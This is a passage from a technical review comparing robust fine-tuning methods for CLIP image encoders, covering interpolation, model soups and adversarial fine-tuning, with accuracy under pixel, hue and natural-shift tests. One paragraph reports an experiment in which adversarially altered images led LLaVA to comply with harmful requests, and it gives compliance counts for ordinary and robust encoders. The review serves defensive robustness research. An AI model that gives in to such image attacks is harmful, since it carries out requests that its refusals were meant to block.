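Their results for CLIP ViT-B/16 are directly comparable. The last two columns add WiSE-FT's interpolation, with $a$ chosen for the best accuracy on held-out ImageNet images.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | ImageNet, interpolated | Shifted sets, interpolated |
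|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | | |
| Head only | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

Interpolation raises accuracy on shifted data by 6.5 points when added to ordinary fine-tuning but by only 1.3 when added to LP-FT, so interpolation and LP-FT largely fix the same problem. Even the best combination raises accuracy far more on ImageNet than on shifted data.

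A model soup averages the weights of many fine-tuned models. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. The best single model scored 80.38% on ImageNet and 47.83% on shifted data. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97% and 51.45%. A "greedy" soup, which adds a model only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall, gave 81.03% and 50.75%. Either soup takes no more compute to run than one model.

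WiSE-FT is less reliable when the zero-shot model performs poorly on the task. On iWildCam, a wildlife-camera dataset, the 2021 study found a gain of 6.2 points under shift, but Goyal and colleagues found none with a smaller CLIP model. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also found no benefit on iWildCam, although interpolation helped every method it tested on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP already performs well.

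### Larger pretraining sets, larger losses

Most of these tests use models fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used much smaller datasets in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*. They took eight test sets related to ImageNet, including renditions, sketches, cartoons and the corruptions of ImageNet-C. They fine-tuned a model on one set and tested it on the other seven, repeated this for each set, and averaged the changes in accuracy.

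The table gives results for three ViT-B/16 models already trained on ImageNet-1K. The first row shows average accuracy in per cent before the extra fine-tuning, and the other rows show changes in percentage points. The soup mixes the original model with three fine-tuned ones.

| | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 42 | 57 | 60 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
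| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |
| Head only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

(The starting accuracies may be about a point too low, because the paper's reported gains imply a higher ObjectNet baseline than the one it lists.)

After ordinary fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model's accuracy drops to about 22%, roughly half that of the model trained only on ImageNet-1K. WiSE-FT and the soup recover part of the loss. Training only the head keeps the LAION-2B model at about 58%, level with the best ImageNet-21K result and well above the best ImageNet-1K result. Updating all the weights on little data therefore destroys much of the benefit of web-scale pretraining, which the frozen encoder retains.

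Hwang and colleagues identify the size of the fine-tuning dataset as a major cause. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model on a few ImageNet photographs per class, accuracy fell on ImageNet as well as on the shifted sets. This looks more like general damage to the model than a specific loss of robustness. Their main comparison also uses one learning rate for every model, although Wortsman and colleagues found in 2021 that a tenfold change in learning rate could alter accuracy under shift by up to 8 points while barely affecting ImageNet accuracy. However, Hwang and colleagues report that varying the learning rate did not remove the damage from small datasets.

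### What remains of CLIP's features

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (May 2026) compared how fine-tuning methods change the encoder's features in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the features active in the original model were still active, compared with 43% after WiSE-FT and 67% after fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance between old and new embeddings.

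Morelli and colleagues' own method, SAE-FT, penalises features that were inactive before fine-tuning, so the model has to adjust the strength of those it already used. They report that SAE-FT matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions, and that the simple distance penalty already recovers most of the robustness.

They illustrate the idea with a fire truck that CLIP mistakes for a pickup. Fine-tuning strengthens a "ladder" feature and weakens "red paint", which both vehicles can share. Repainting the truck should then be less likely to fool the model. For the red fox, fine-tuning might instead make the model rely more on colour, because orange fur helps separate it from ImageNet's grey and Arctic foxes. Keeping CLIP's features therefore doesn't determine how much weight the classifier gives to colour.

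### Results under attack

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, tested fine-tuned CLIP models against optimised pixel attacks limited to 4/255. ViT-B/16 models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT or FLYP scored between 81.3% and 82.6% on unaltered ImageNet photographs, but all three scored 0.00% under attack. Zero-shot CLIP also falls to zero under such attacks, so these methods had no resistance to preserve.

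Chopra and colleagues also compared the average embedding of each class before and after a change to the images. With WiSE-FT on ViT-B/32, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for natural shifts but 0.57 for attacked images. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.84 and 0.48. WiSE-FT made the embeddings slightly more stable in both cases, but not nearly enough to stop the attack.

Weight averaging can pass on resistance if one of the averaged models has it. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) interpolated between a ViT-B/16 trained on attacked images and a version of it fine-tuned on ordinary ones, which let them trade clean accuracy smoothly against robust accuracy. The resistance came from the training on attacked images. AdvFLYP, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), is also an adversarial method and is distinct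 from FLYP, whose paper has a similar title.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can preserve robustness to random changes. In ImageNet-RIB, the ImageNet-1K model started at 56.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions include brightness and contrast. After fine-tuning on each of the seven other datasets, its average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 58.0% with WiSE-FT. However, the model was not pretrained at web scale, and these figures combine colour changes with blur, noise and weather.

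As of October 2026, tests of WiSE-FT, FLYP or ordinary model soups on optimised colour or texture attacks, or on edited attributes, do not seem to be in the literature, though one could be hidden in an appendix. Natural-shift results are a poor substitute. The 2021 WiSE-FT study limited itself to situations "when no active adversary is present", and none of the training objectives includes an attacker. The original methods all minimise an average loss over the training images, whereas training against an attacker minimises the loss at the worst setting $t$ of a change $A$:

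$$\min_w\ \mathbb E\,[\mathcal L(f_w(x),y)]\qquad\text{against}\qquad \min_w\ \mathbb E\,\Big[\max_t\ \mathcal L(f_w(A(x,t)),y)\Big]$$

The edited photographs of ImageNet-E are a further warning, because fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on them even as its accuracy on renditions fell.

Interpolation could still help against a hue attack, at least in the case where only the head changes. Suppose the classifier chooses between two classes, and its margin is the score of the right class minus that of the wrong one. These are invented margins for one photograph at three hues:

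| Hue rotation | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 120° | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 240° | 3 | −1 | 1 |

An attacker can fool each original model at one of the three hues, but can't fool the mixture at any of them. If both models failed at the same hue, the mixture would fail there too. Such overlap is less likely with a hue attack than with a pixel attack, because a hue attack has far fewer settings.

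Interpolation could also make a model less resistant to hue changes. In the 36-model comparison, random hue rotations fooled OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP models more easily than several models fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. If fine-tuning adds resistance to hue changes, moving back towards the zero-shot weights would lose some of that resistance.

### Sweeping from the old weights to the new

An experiment that needs fairly little compute could distinguish between these possibilities. One could fine-tune CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet once, build eleven models by setting $a$ to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and test each on the same 5,000 photographs at all 360 whole-degree hue rotations. The same set of predictions would give three curves: clean accuracy (at 0°), random-hue accuracy (the average over all angles) and optimised-hue accuracy (the share of photographs labelled correctly at every angle).

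This requires 19.8 million classifications, or about 18.5 hours at the speed Nie and colleagues measured for CLIP. Human raters would again need to check the rotated pictures that fool the models.

If the optimised-hue curve peaks between the two ends, interpolation protects photographs that neither parent model could. If only the random-hue curve rises, each vulnerable photograph fails at fewer hue angles, but an attacker can still fool the model on as many photographs. Clean accuracy will probably rise by more than ten points between $a=0$ and its peak, so the plot should also show optimised-hue accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

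The same sweep would work for FLYP and LP-FT, and a soup could replace the fine-tuned model. Texture attacks need a gradient search, which must be rerun from scratch for each value of $a$. Reusing images optimised against the zero-shot model would make fine-tuning look protective, because those images would be hardest for the models closest to that model. ImageNet-D has the same bias because its images were selected partly using zero-shot CLIP models, so an unselected pool would be a fairer test of edited backgrounds and materials.

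## Adversarial fine-tuning and adversarial pretraining at web scale

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves CLIP defenceless against optimised pixel attacks because the training includes no such attacks. In adversarial fine-tuning, an attack alters the training images at each step to fool the current model, and the model then learns from the altered images. This can raise CLIP's ImageNet accuracy under an attack of 2/255 from zero to 62%. But the main methods train against changes of at most 4/255 per colour channel, and even a slight change of hue can be larger than that. The resulting models have rarely been tested on colour, texture or attributes, and they do worse than ordinary CLIP on several related tests.

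### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, trains CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet. For each photograph $x_i$, the attack looks for the altered version $z$ that fits the correct class name $y_i$ worst. Training then pulls $z$ back towards that name:

$$\min_\phi\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{s_{y_i}(z)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(z)}}$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder, $s_k(z)$ is the cosine similarity between the embedding of $z$ and the text embedding for class $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the pixel bound. PGD approximates the worst-case $z$.

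*Robust CLIP* identifies two drawbacks of TeCoA. TeCoA fine-tunes the encoder using only ImageNet's 1,000 class names, so the embeddings of other kinds of image can become badly distorted. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so the length can drift during training. This drift harms systems such as LLaVA, which use the raw embedding.

FARE, the alternative that the same paper proposes, uses neither labels nor text. It trains the encoder so that even the worst embedding within the pixel bound stays close to the one that the original CLIP, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, gives the unaltered photograph:

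$$\min_\phi\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

If this loss is small, the new encoder also maps unaltered images close to their original embeddings, so users can swap it into an existing system without retraining the rest. Zero-shot classification also changes little, because the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most $2/\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|$ times the distance between the original and new image embeddings.

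Both methods take little compute compared with pretraining. Two epochs on ImageNet, with ten search steps and one training step per image, require about 28 million passes through the network. CLIP's pretraining took 12.8 billion passes (32 epochs of 400 million images), so fine-tuning adds about 0.2%.

### Four later variants

PMG-AFT (2024) keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms. The first penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's class probabilities for an attacked image and the original CLIP's probabilities for the same attacked image. The second penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the attacked image and its probabilities for the unaltered image.

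TGA-ZSR (2024) instead penalises changes in attention. It uses the text embedding of the correct class to map which parts of the picture match that class, and trains the model to keep this map close to the original CLIP's.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) introduces SAFT, which changes the text used to generate attacks. The researchers first attacked pictures of six kinds of animal using the standard prompt "A photo of a" plus the class name. Every attacked picture became less similar to that prompt, but only 64.8% became less similar to fuller descriptions written by a language model. SAFT therefore uses attacks that lower a picture's average similarity to five descriptions of its class, such as "a furry mammal with four legs that barks", and trains the encoder to restore that similarity. A description of a red fox would probably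 mention its reddish fur, so this training might tie the class more closely to its colour.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain*, from April 2026, introduces AdvFLYP, which replaces ImageNet with a million image-text pairs from LAION-400M and returns to CLIP's contrastive loss. The attack alters all 256 images in a batch together to make the matching of images and captions as poor as possible. The image encoder then learns to match the altered images to their captions while the text encoder stays fixed. A full version adds PMG-AFT's penalties on probabilities and similar penalties on embeddings.

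### Accuracy under pixel attacks

*Robust CLIP* tested TeCoA and FARE on the ViT-L/14 encoder with two 100-step versions of APGD. The number after each name is the perturbation bound used in training, in units of 1/255. "Others" is the average over 13 other datasets, and all results are accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | Others, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Others, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, 4/255 |
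|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 43.1 | 16.6 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 33.3 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does best on ImageNet, which it was trained on with labels, but loses more clean accuracy than FARE on other datasets. FARE-4's half-point lead over TeCoA-4 in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. FARE-4 scores 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% with one, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE-4 averages 31.0% and TeCoA-4 averages 30.9%.

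The AdvFLYP study compared more methods on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder. Every method used only two search steps in training, at a bound of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
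| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 33.9 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 34.9 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8 | 37.7 | 20.4 | 4.0 |

FARE performs much worse relative to TeCoA here than in the first table. The weaker training attack may be the reason, but the encoder and most of the datasets also differ.

The two 2026 studies report conflicting results for TGA-ZSR. In the AdvFLYP study, it keeps about 38% accuracy under PGD and under CW, another gradient attack, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. This pattern usually means that the weaker searches got stuck, as PGD did on DINOv2. Zhang and colleagues report 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at the same bound. They fine-tuned it on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small pictures, which may account for some of the difference. However, they also report higher accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack (49.0%)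 than under PGD (47.9%). AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, so their version may have been too weak.

This also makes SAFT's results uncertain, because SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR's loss. With ViT-B/32, SAFT averages 55.3% accuracy on the unaltered images of 15 datasets and 35.4% under PGD at 1/255, compared with 54.6% and 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Under AutoAttack, its lead over TGA-ZSR shrinks to 1.2 points.

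SAFT's advantage also depends heavily on the number of descriptions. With five per class, it averages 53.2% under PGD on four datasets, but with four it averages 45.4% and with six 48.6%. TGA-ZSR averages 47.1% on the same datasets, which is higher than SAFT's average for five of the ten description counts from one to ten. There is no obvious reason why five descriptions would work so much better than four.

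SAFT's results for the larger ViT-L/14 appear to contain a copying error, because the accuracy listed for attacked images is the same as for clean images on three of the 15 datasets. Excluding those three, SAFT still leads FARE, with an average accuracy of 49.0% against 37.9% under PGD at 1/255.

### Five degrees of hue

None of these bounds covers even a small rotation of a strong colour. Pure red has channel values of 255 for red and 0 for green and blue. In the usual colour wheel, rotating it by $\theta$ degrees towards yellow raises the green channel by

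$$255\times\frac{\theta}{60}$$

for angles up to 60 degrees. Five degrees gives about 21 levels, at least five times the largest change that these methods train against. A bound of 4/255 allows pure red to rotate by less than one degree. The medium budget of the HSV attack in ImageNet-UA, about 11 degrees, would change the green channel by about 46 levels.

For less saturated colours, the difference between the highest and lowest channel replaces the 255. Orange fox fur with values of 200, 110 and 50 has a difference of 150, so rotating its hue by five degrees changes the green channel by 12 or 13 levels. The hue of a nearly grey pixel with a difference of 24 could rotate by ten degrees within the 4/255 bound. Pixel-attack training therefore covers noticeable hue rotations only in nearly grey pixels.

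Resistance extends past the training bound, but in the second table it falls quickly. The full version of AdvFLYP, trained at 1/255, has an accuracy of 37.7% at that bound, 20.4% at twice the bound and 4.0% at four times. A pixel attack allowed 21 levels would presumably succeed on almost every image. A five-degree rotation produces only one of the vast number of images such an attack could choose, and nobody selected it as the worst. The model may therefore well classify it correctly, but the pixel results alone are not enough to establish this.

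FARE is also limited with colour because its training target for any picture is the embedding that the original CLIP gives that picture. If its loss were zero on every possible image, the new encoder would embed a green fox exactly as CLIP does, with the same mistakes. Real training covers only ordinary photographs and never reaches zero loss, so the new encoder will differ somewhat from CLIP, but nothing in the method pushes it towards the right answer. TeCoA isn't tied to CLIP's original embeddings and could make the encoder either more or less sensitive to colour.

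A small change to FARE's formula would make it train against hue directly. Let $T(x,t)$ be picture $x$ with its hue rotated by angle $t$:

$$\min_\phi\ \sum_i\ \max_{t}\ \big\|\phi(T(x_i,t))-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

The target is now the embedding of the fox in its natural colour, so training pulls the green fox's embedding towards the red one's. Trying 36 angles per photograph would take 36 forward passes, roughly as much compute as ten PGD steps, since each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes more compute than the forward pass. Training this way could also remove colour information that the encoder needs, for example to tell a red fox from an Arctic fox.

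### Results outside the pixel bound

The clearest measured evidence that training against pixel attacks improves robustness to optimised patterns still comes from Kaufmann and colleagues, who found higher UA2 in ResNet-50s trained this way. Those models had no web-scale pretraining. As of October 2026, similar tests of TeCoA, FARE or their successors on optimised colour or texture attacks are hard to find.

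In one experiment, FARE showed resistance to pixel changes far larger than those it was trained on. *Robust CLIP* tested LLaVA with images altered to make it comply with 40 harmful requests. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 requests when the image was unaltered and 28 when the attack could change each channel by up to 32/255. With FARE-4, which was trained on changes of only up to 4/255, it complied with 13 and 16. At 64/255, compliance rose to 36 requests with CLIP and 23 with FARE-4. The paper notes that stronger versions of this attack may exist, so the result could overstate the protection. It still suggests that a pixel change as large as the one caused by a five-degree rotation does not necessarily defeat these encoders.

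Unattacked pictures give a less favourable result. The AdvFLYP study tested the ViT-B/32 models on ordinary ImageNet photographs and four shifted sets.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.8 | 65.1 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 33.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.7 | 59.9 | 36.9 | 12.3 | 21.5 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 52.4 | 60.4 | 37.1 | 13.3 | 22.4 |

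PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP both lose more than half of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A and about a third on ObjectNet. Adversarial fine-tuning is the most likely cause. PMG-AFT is more accurate than CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a general loss of skill can't explain its results. Training on ImageNet photographs is also an unlikely cause, because AdvFLYP trained on web images and shows the same pattern. ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds and poses are a kind of attribute change, so adversarial fine-tuning seems to make CLIP worse at average-case attribute changes while protecting it from pixel attacks.

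Accuracy on renditions and sketches falls much less. The larger models in *Robust CLIP* show a similar pattern. FARE-4 scores 56.7% on sketches, compared with CLIP's 59.6%. On DTD, which tests naming surface textures, it scores 43.8% to CLIP's 55.2%. On EuroSAT, which tests classifying land types in satellite images, it scores 18.3% to CLIP's 62.6%. These results are consistent with an encoder that relies more on outlines and less on fine surface detail, a tendency that earlier studies found in attack-trained ImageNet networks. Such an encoder might cope better with an image of a fox with a snakeskin texture.

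The evidence for this is indirect. FARE-4 loses just as large a share of its accuracy on flowers and aircraft models as it does on textures, so it may be losing fine detail of every kind. A cue-conflict test of the FARE and TeCoA encoders would show whether they favour shape over a misleading texture.

### A test of 22 models

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) is a broader comparison of 22 vision-language models. The models include three of OpenAI's CLIP models, four SigLIP 2 models and six adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models (four FARE and two TeCoA), which Jia and colleagues call robust CLIP. They tested classification, answering questions about pictures, and segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to an object). Only one of the four difficult test sets for classification consists of colour and attribute changes.

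| Test set | What makes the pictures difficult | Colour, texture or attribute change? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-typo | the name of a wrong class, added digitally | no, written words |
| RTA-100 | misleading printed or handwritten labels on real objects | no, written words |
| ImageNet-A | unedited photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified | not by design, though some show unusual surroundings |
| LangAdv | generated animals with unusual colours, clothes, poses or weather | yes, colour and other attributes |

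To make LangAdv, Jia and colleagues wrote 20 prompts for each of ten animals and used a genetic algorithm to recombine and mutate them over eight generations. The algorithm favoured prompts whose pictures a target classifier got wrong but CLIP still matched to the animal's name. One prompt was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". The search optimises the pictures against one classifier, and the other models receive the same fixed set, so for them LangAdv consists of selected edits. The prompts also change several attributes at once, so a wrong answer on the green dogs could be due to the fog or the clothes.

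Ordinary CLIP scores 38.25% on LangAdv, where guessing would give 10%. As with ImageNet-D, the score is low partly because the prompts were selected to fool a target classifier, and the final ones did so more than 84% of the time. Jia and colleagues don't describe any human check of the generated animal images, so some labels may be wrong.

Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. It scored lower on ImageNet-A (34.17%) and RTA-100 (31.6%), although the two groups were comparable on standard ImageNet. Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning can amplify weaknesses to naturally difficult images. They say robust CLIP also falls behind on linguistically altered inputs, but they plot its LangAdv score without giving the number. These scores are averages over groups of models that may differ in size, so the comparison is less controlled than the ViT-B/32 results above.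 Both studies found that robust CLIP did worse on ImageNet-A.

SigLIP 2 did best in nearly every setting without any adversarial fine-tuning, so on these test sets a newer pretraining recipe helped more than training CLIP against pixel attacks. Jia and colleagues suspect the reason is a more varied mix of training data, but SigLIP 2 also has a different loss and extra training objectives, and their comparison does not separate the effects of these changes.

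Jia and colleagues also claim that CLIP relies too much on local textures, but their evidence is about written words. Heat maps show that the image regions influencing CLIP's answer shift from the object to the text printed over it. Switching off certain individual attention heads (units that combine information from different parts of the image) changes CLIP's accuracy considerably, and some of these heads respond strongly to text. Jia and colleagues also describe the problem as reliance on "local textual artifacts", which fits the evidence better than "textures". For LangAdv, they found no particular heads responsible and suggest that the failure is more diffuse. None of this shows how CLIP would respond to a fox with the wrong surface.

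Robust CLIP's heat maps are smoother but still react to text. This is expected because its training limits the attacker to pixel changes of at most 4/255, which are too small to write a readable word on most pictures. An encoder can therefore learn to resist every change within that bound without learning anything about misleading words.

### Attacks from the start of pretraining

Adversarial fine-tuning introduces attacks after CLIP has done nearly all of its learning. Pretraining could instead include attacks throughout, but the computation required is a serious obstacle. Ten search steps per image would increase CLIP's 12.8 billion training passes to about 141 billion. Zhang and colleagues describe such training from scratch as computationally intensive and use only fine-tuning.

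*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed by doing most of the training on shortened image inputs with a weak attack, followed by a brief final stage on full-size images with a stronger attack. A CLIP text encoder turns captions into training targets, so the images need no class labels. The researchers trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B. It beat the previous best ImageNet results under AutoAttack by 11.4 points for L-infinity attacks, 14.2 for L2 attacks and 12.9 for L1 attacks (which limit the sum of all the pixel changes). Training used only L-infinity attacks, so the L2 and L1 gains show transfer to attacks the model wasn't trained on, although all three kinds work on raw pixels.

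*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to CLIP, training it from scratch on adversarially altered images at web scale. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was about 20% higher than that of the best earlier adversarially trained CLIP models.

More images would plausibly start to help at this point because adversarial training lowers the error at the worst setting the search can find, whereas ordinary training targets the average error. Each additional image therefore trains the model on the settings an attacker would exploit.

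The large projects can't show how much of the gain comes from data, because their models also differ from earlier ones in size or training method. AdvFLYP includes a smaller test that keeps the model and method the same. Increasing the training data from 100,000 web pairs to a million raised average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 31.8% to 37.7%, and clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8%. The amount of computation may also have differed, because training continued until validation accuracy stopped improving.

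Using more web images helped, but they were only slightly better than ImageNet photographs with good captions. Another AdvFLYP experiment replaced the web pairs with all the ImageNet training images, captioned by a vision-language model, and kept the full version's loss and penalties. This model averaged 36.9% under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 37.7% for the full version on web pairs and 33.9% for PMG-AFT on ImageNet labels. About four fifths of AdvFLYP's advantage over PMG-AFT therefore appears without any web images. ImageNet has slightly more training images than the million web pairs, so this comparison concerns the kind of data and provides little evidence of what a billion pairs would add.

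Scale also has limits against pixel attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling laws for CIFAR-10 to predict that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, partly because some attacked pictures no longer clearly show their original class. Larger perturbation bounds make this problem worse, and strong colour attacks would cause it too.

The AdvFLYP models could help show whether training on pixel attacks at web scale also protects against colour changes. Researchers could test the original CLIP and the versions trained on 100,000 and a million pairs at all 360 whole-degree hue rotations. If resistance to pixel attacks carries over to colour, the million-pair version should have the largest share of photographs classified correctly at all 360 angles. If that share stays flat or falls below CLIP's, as accuracy on ImageNet-A did, more pixel-attack training would be the wrong remedy,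 and the hue version of FARE's loss would be the better candidate for scaling up.
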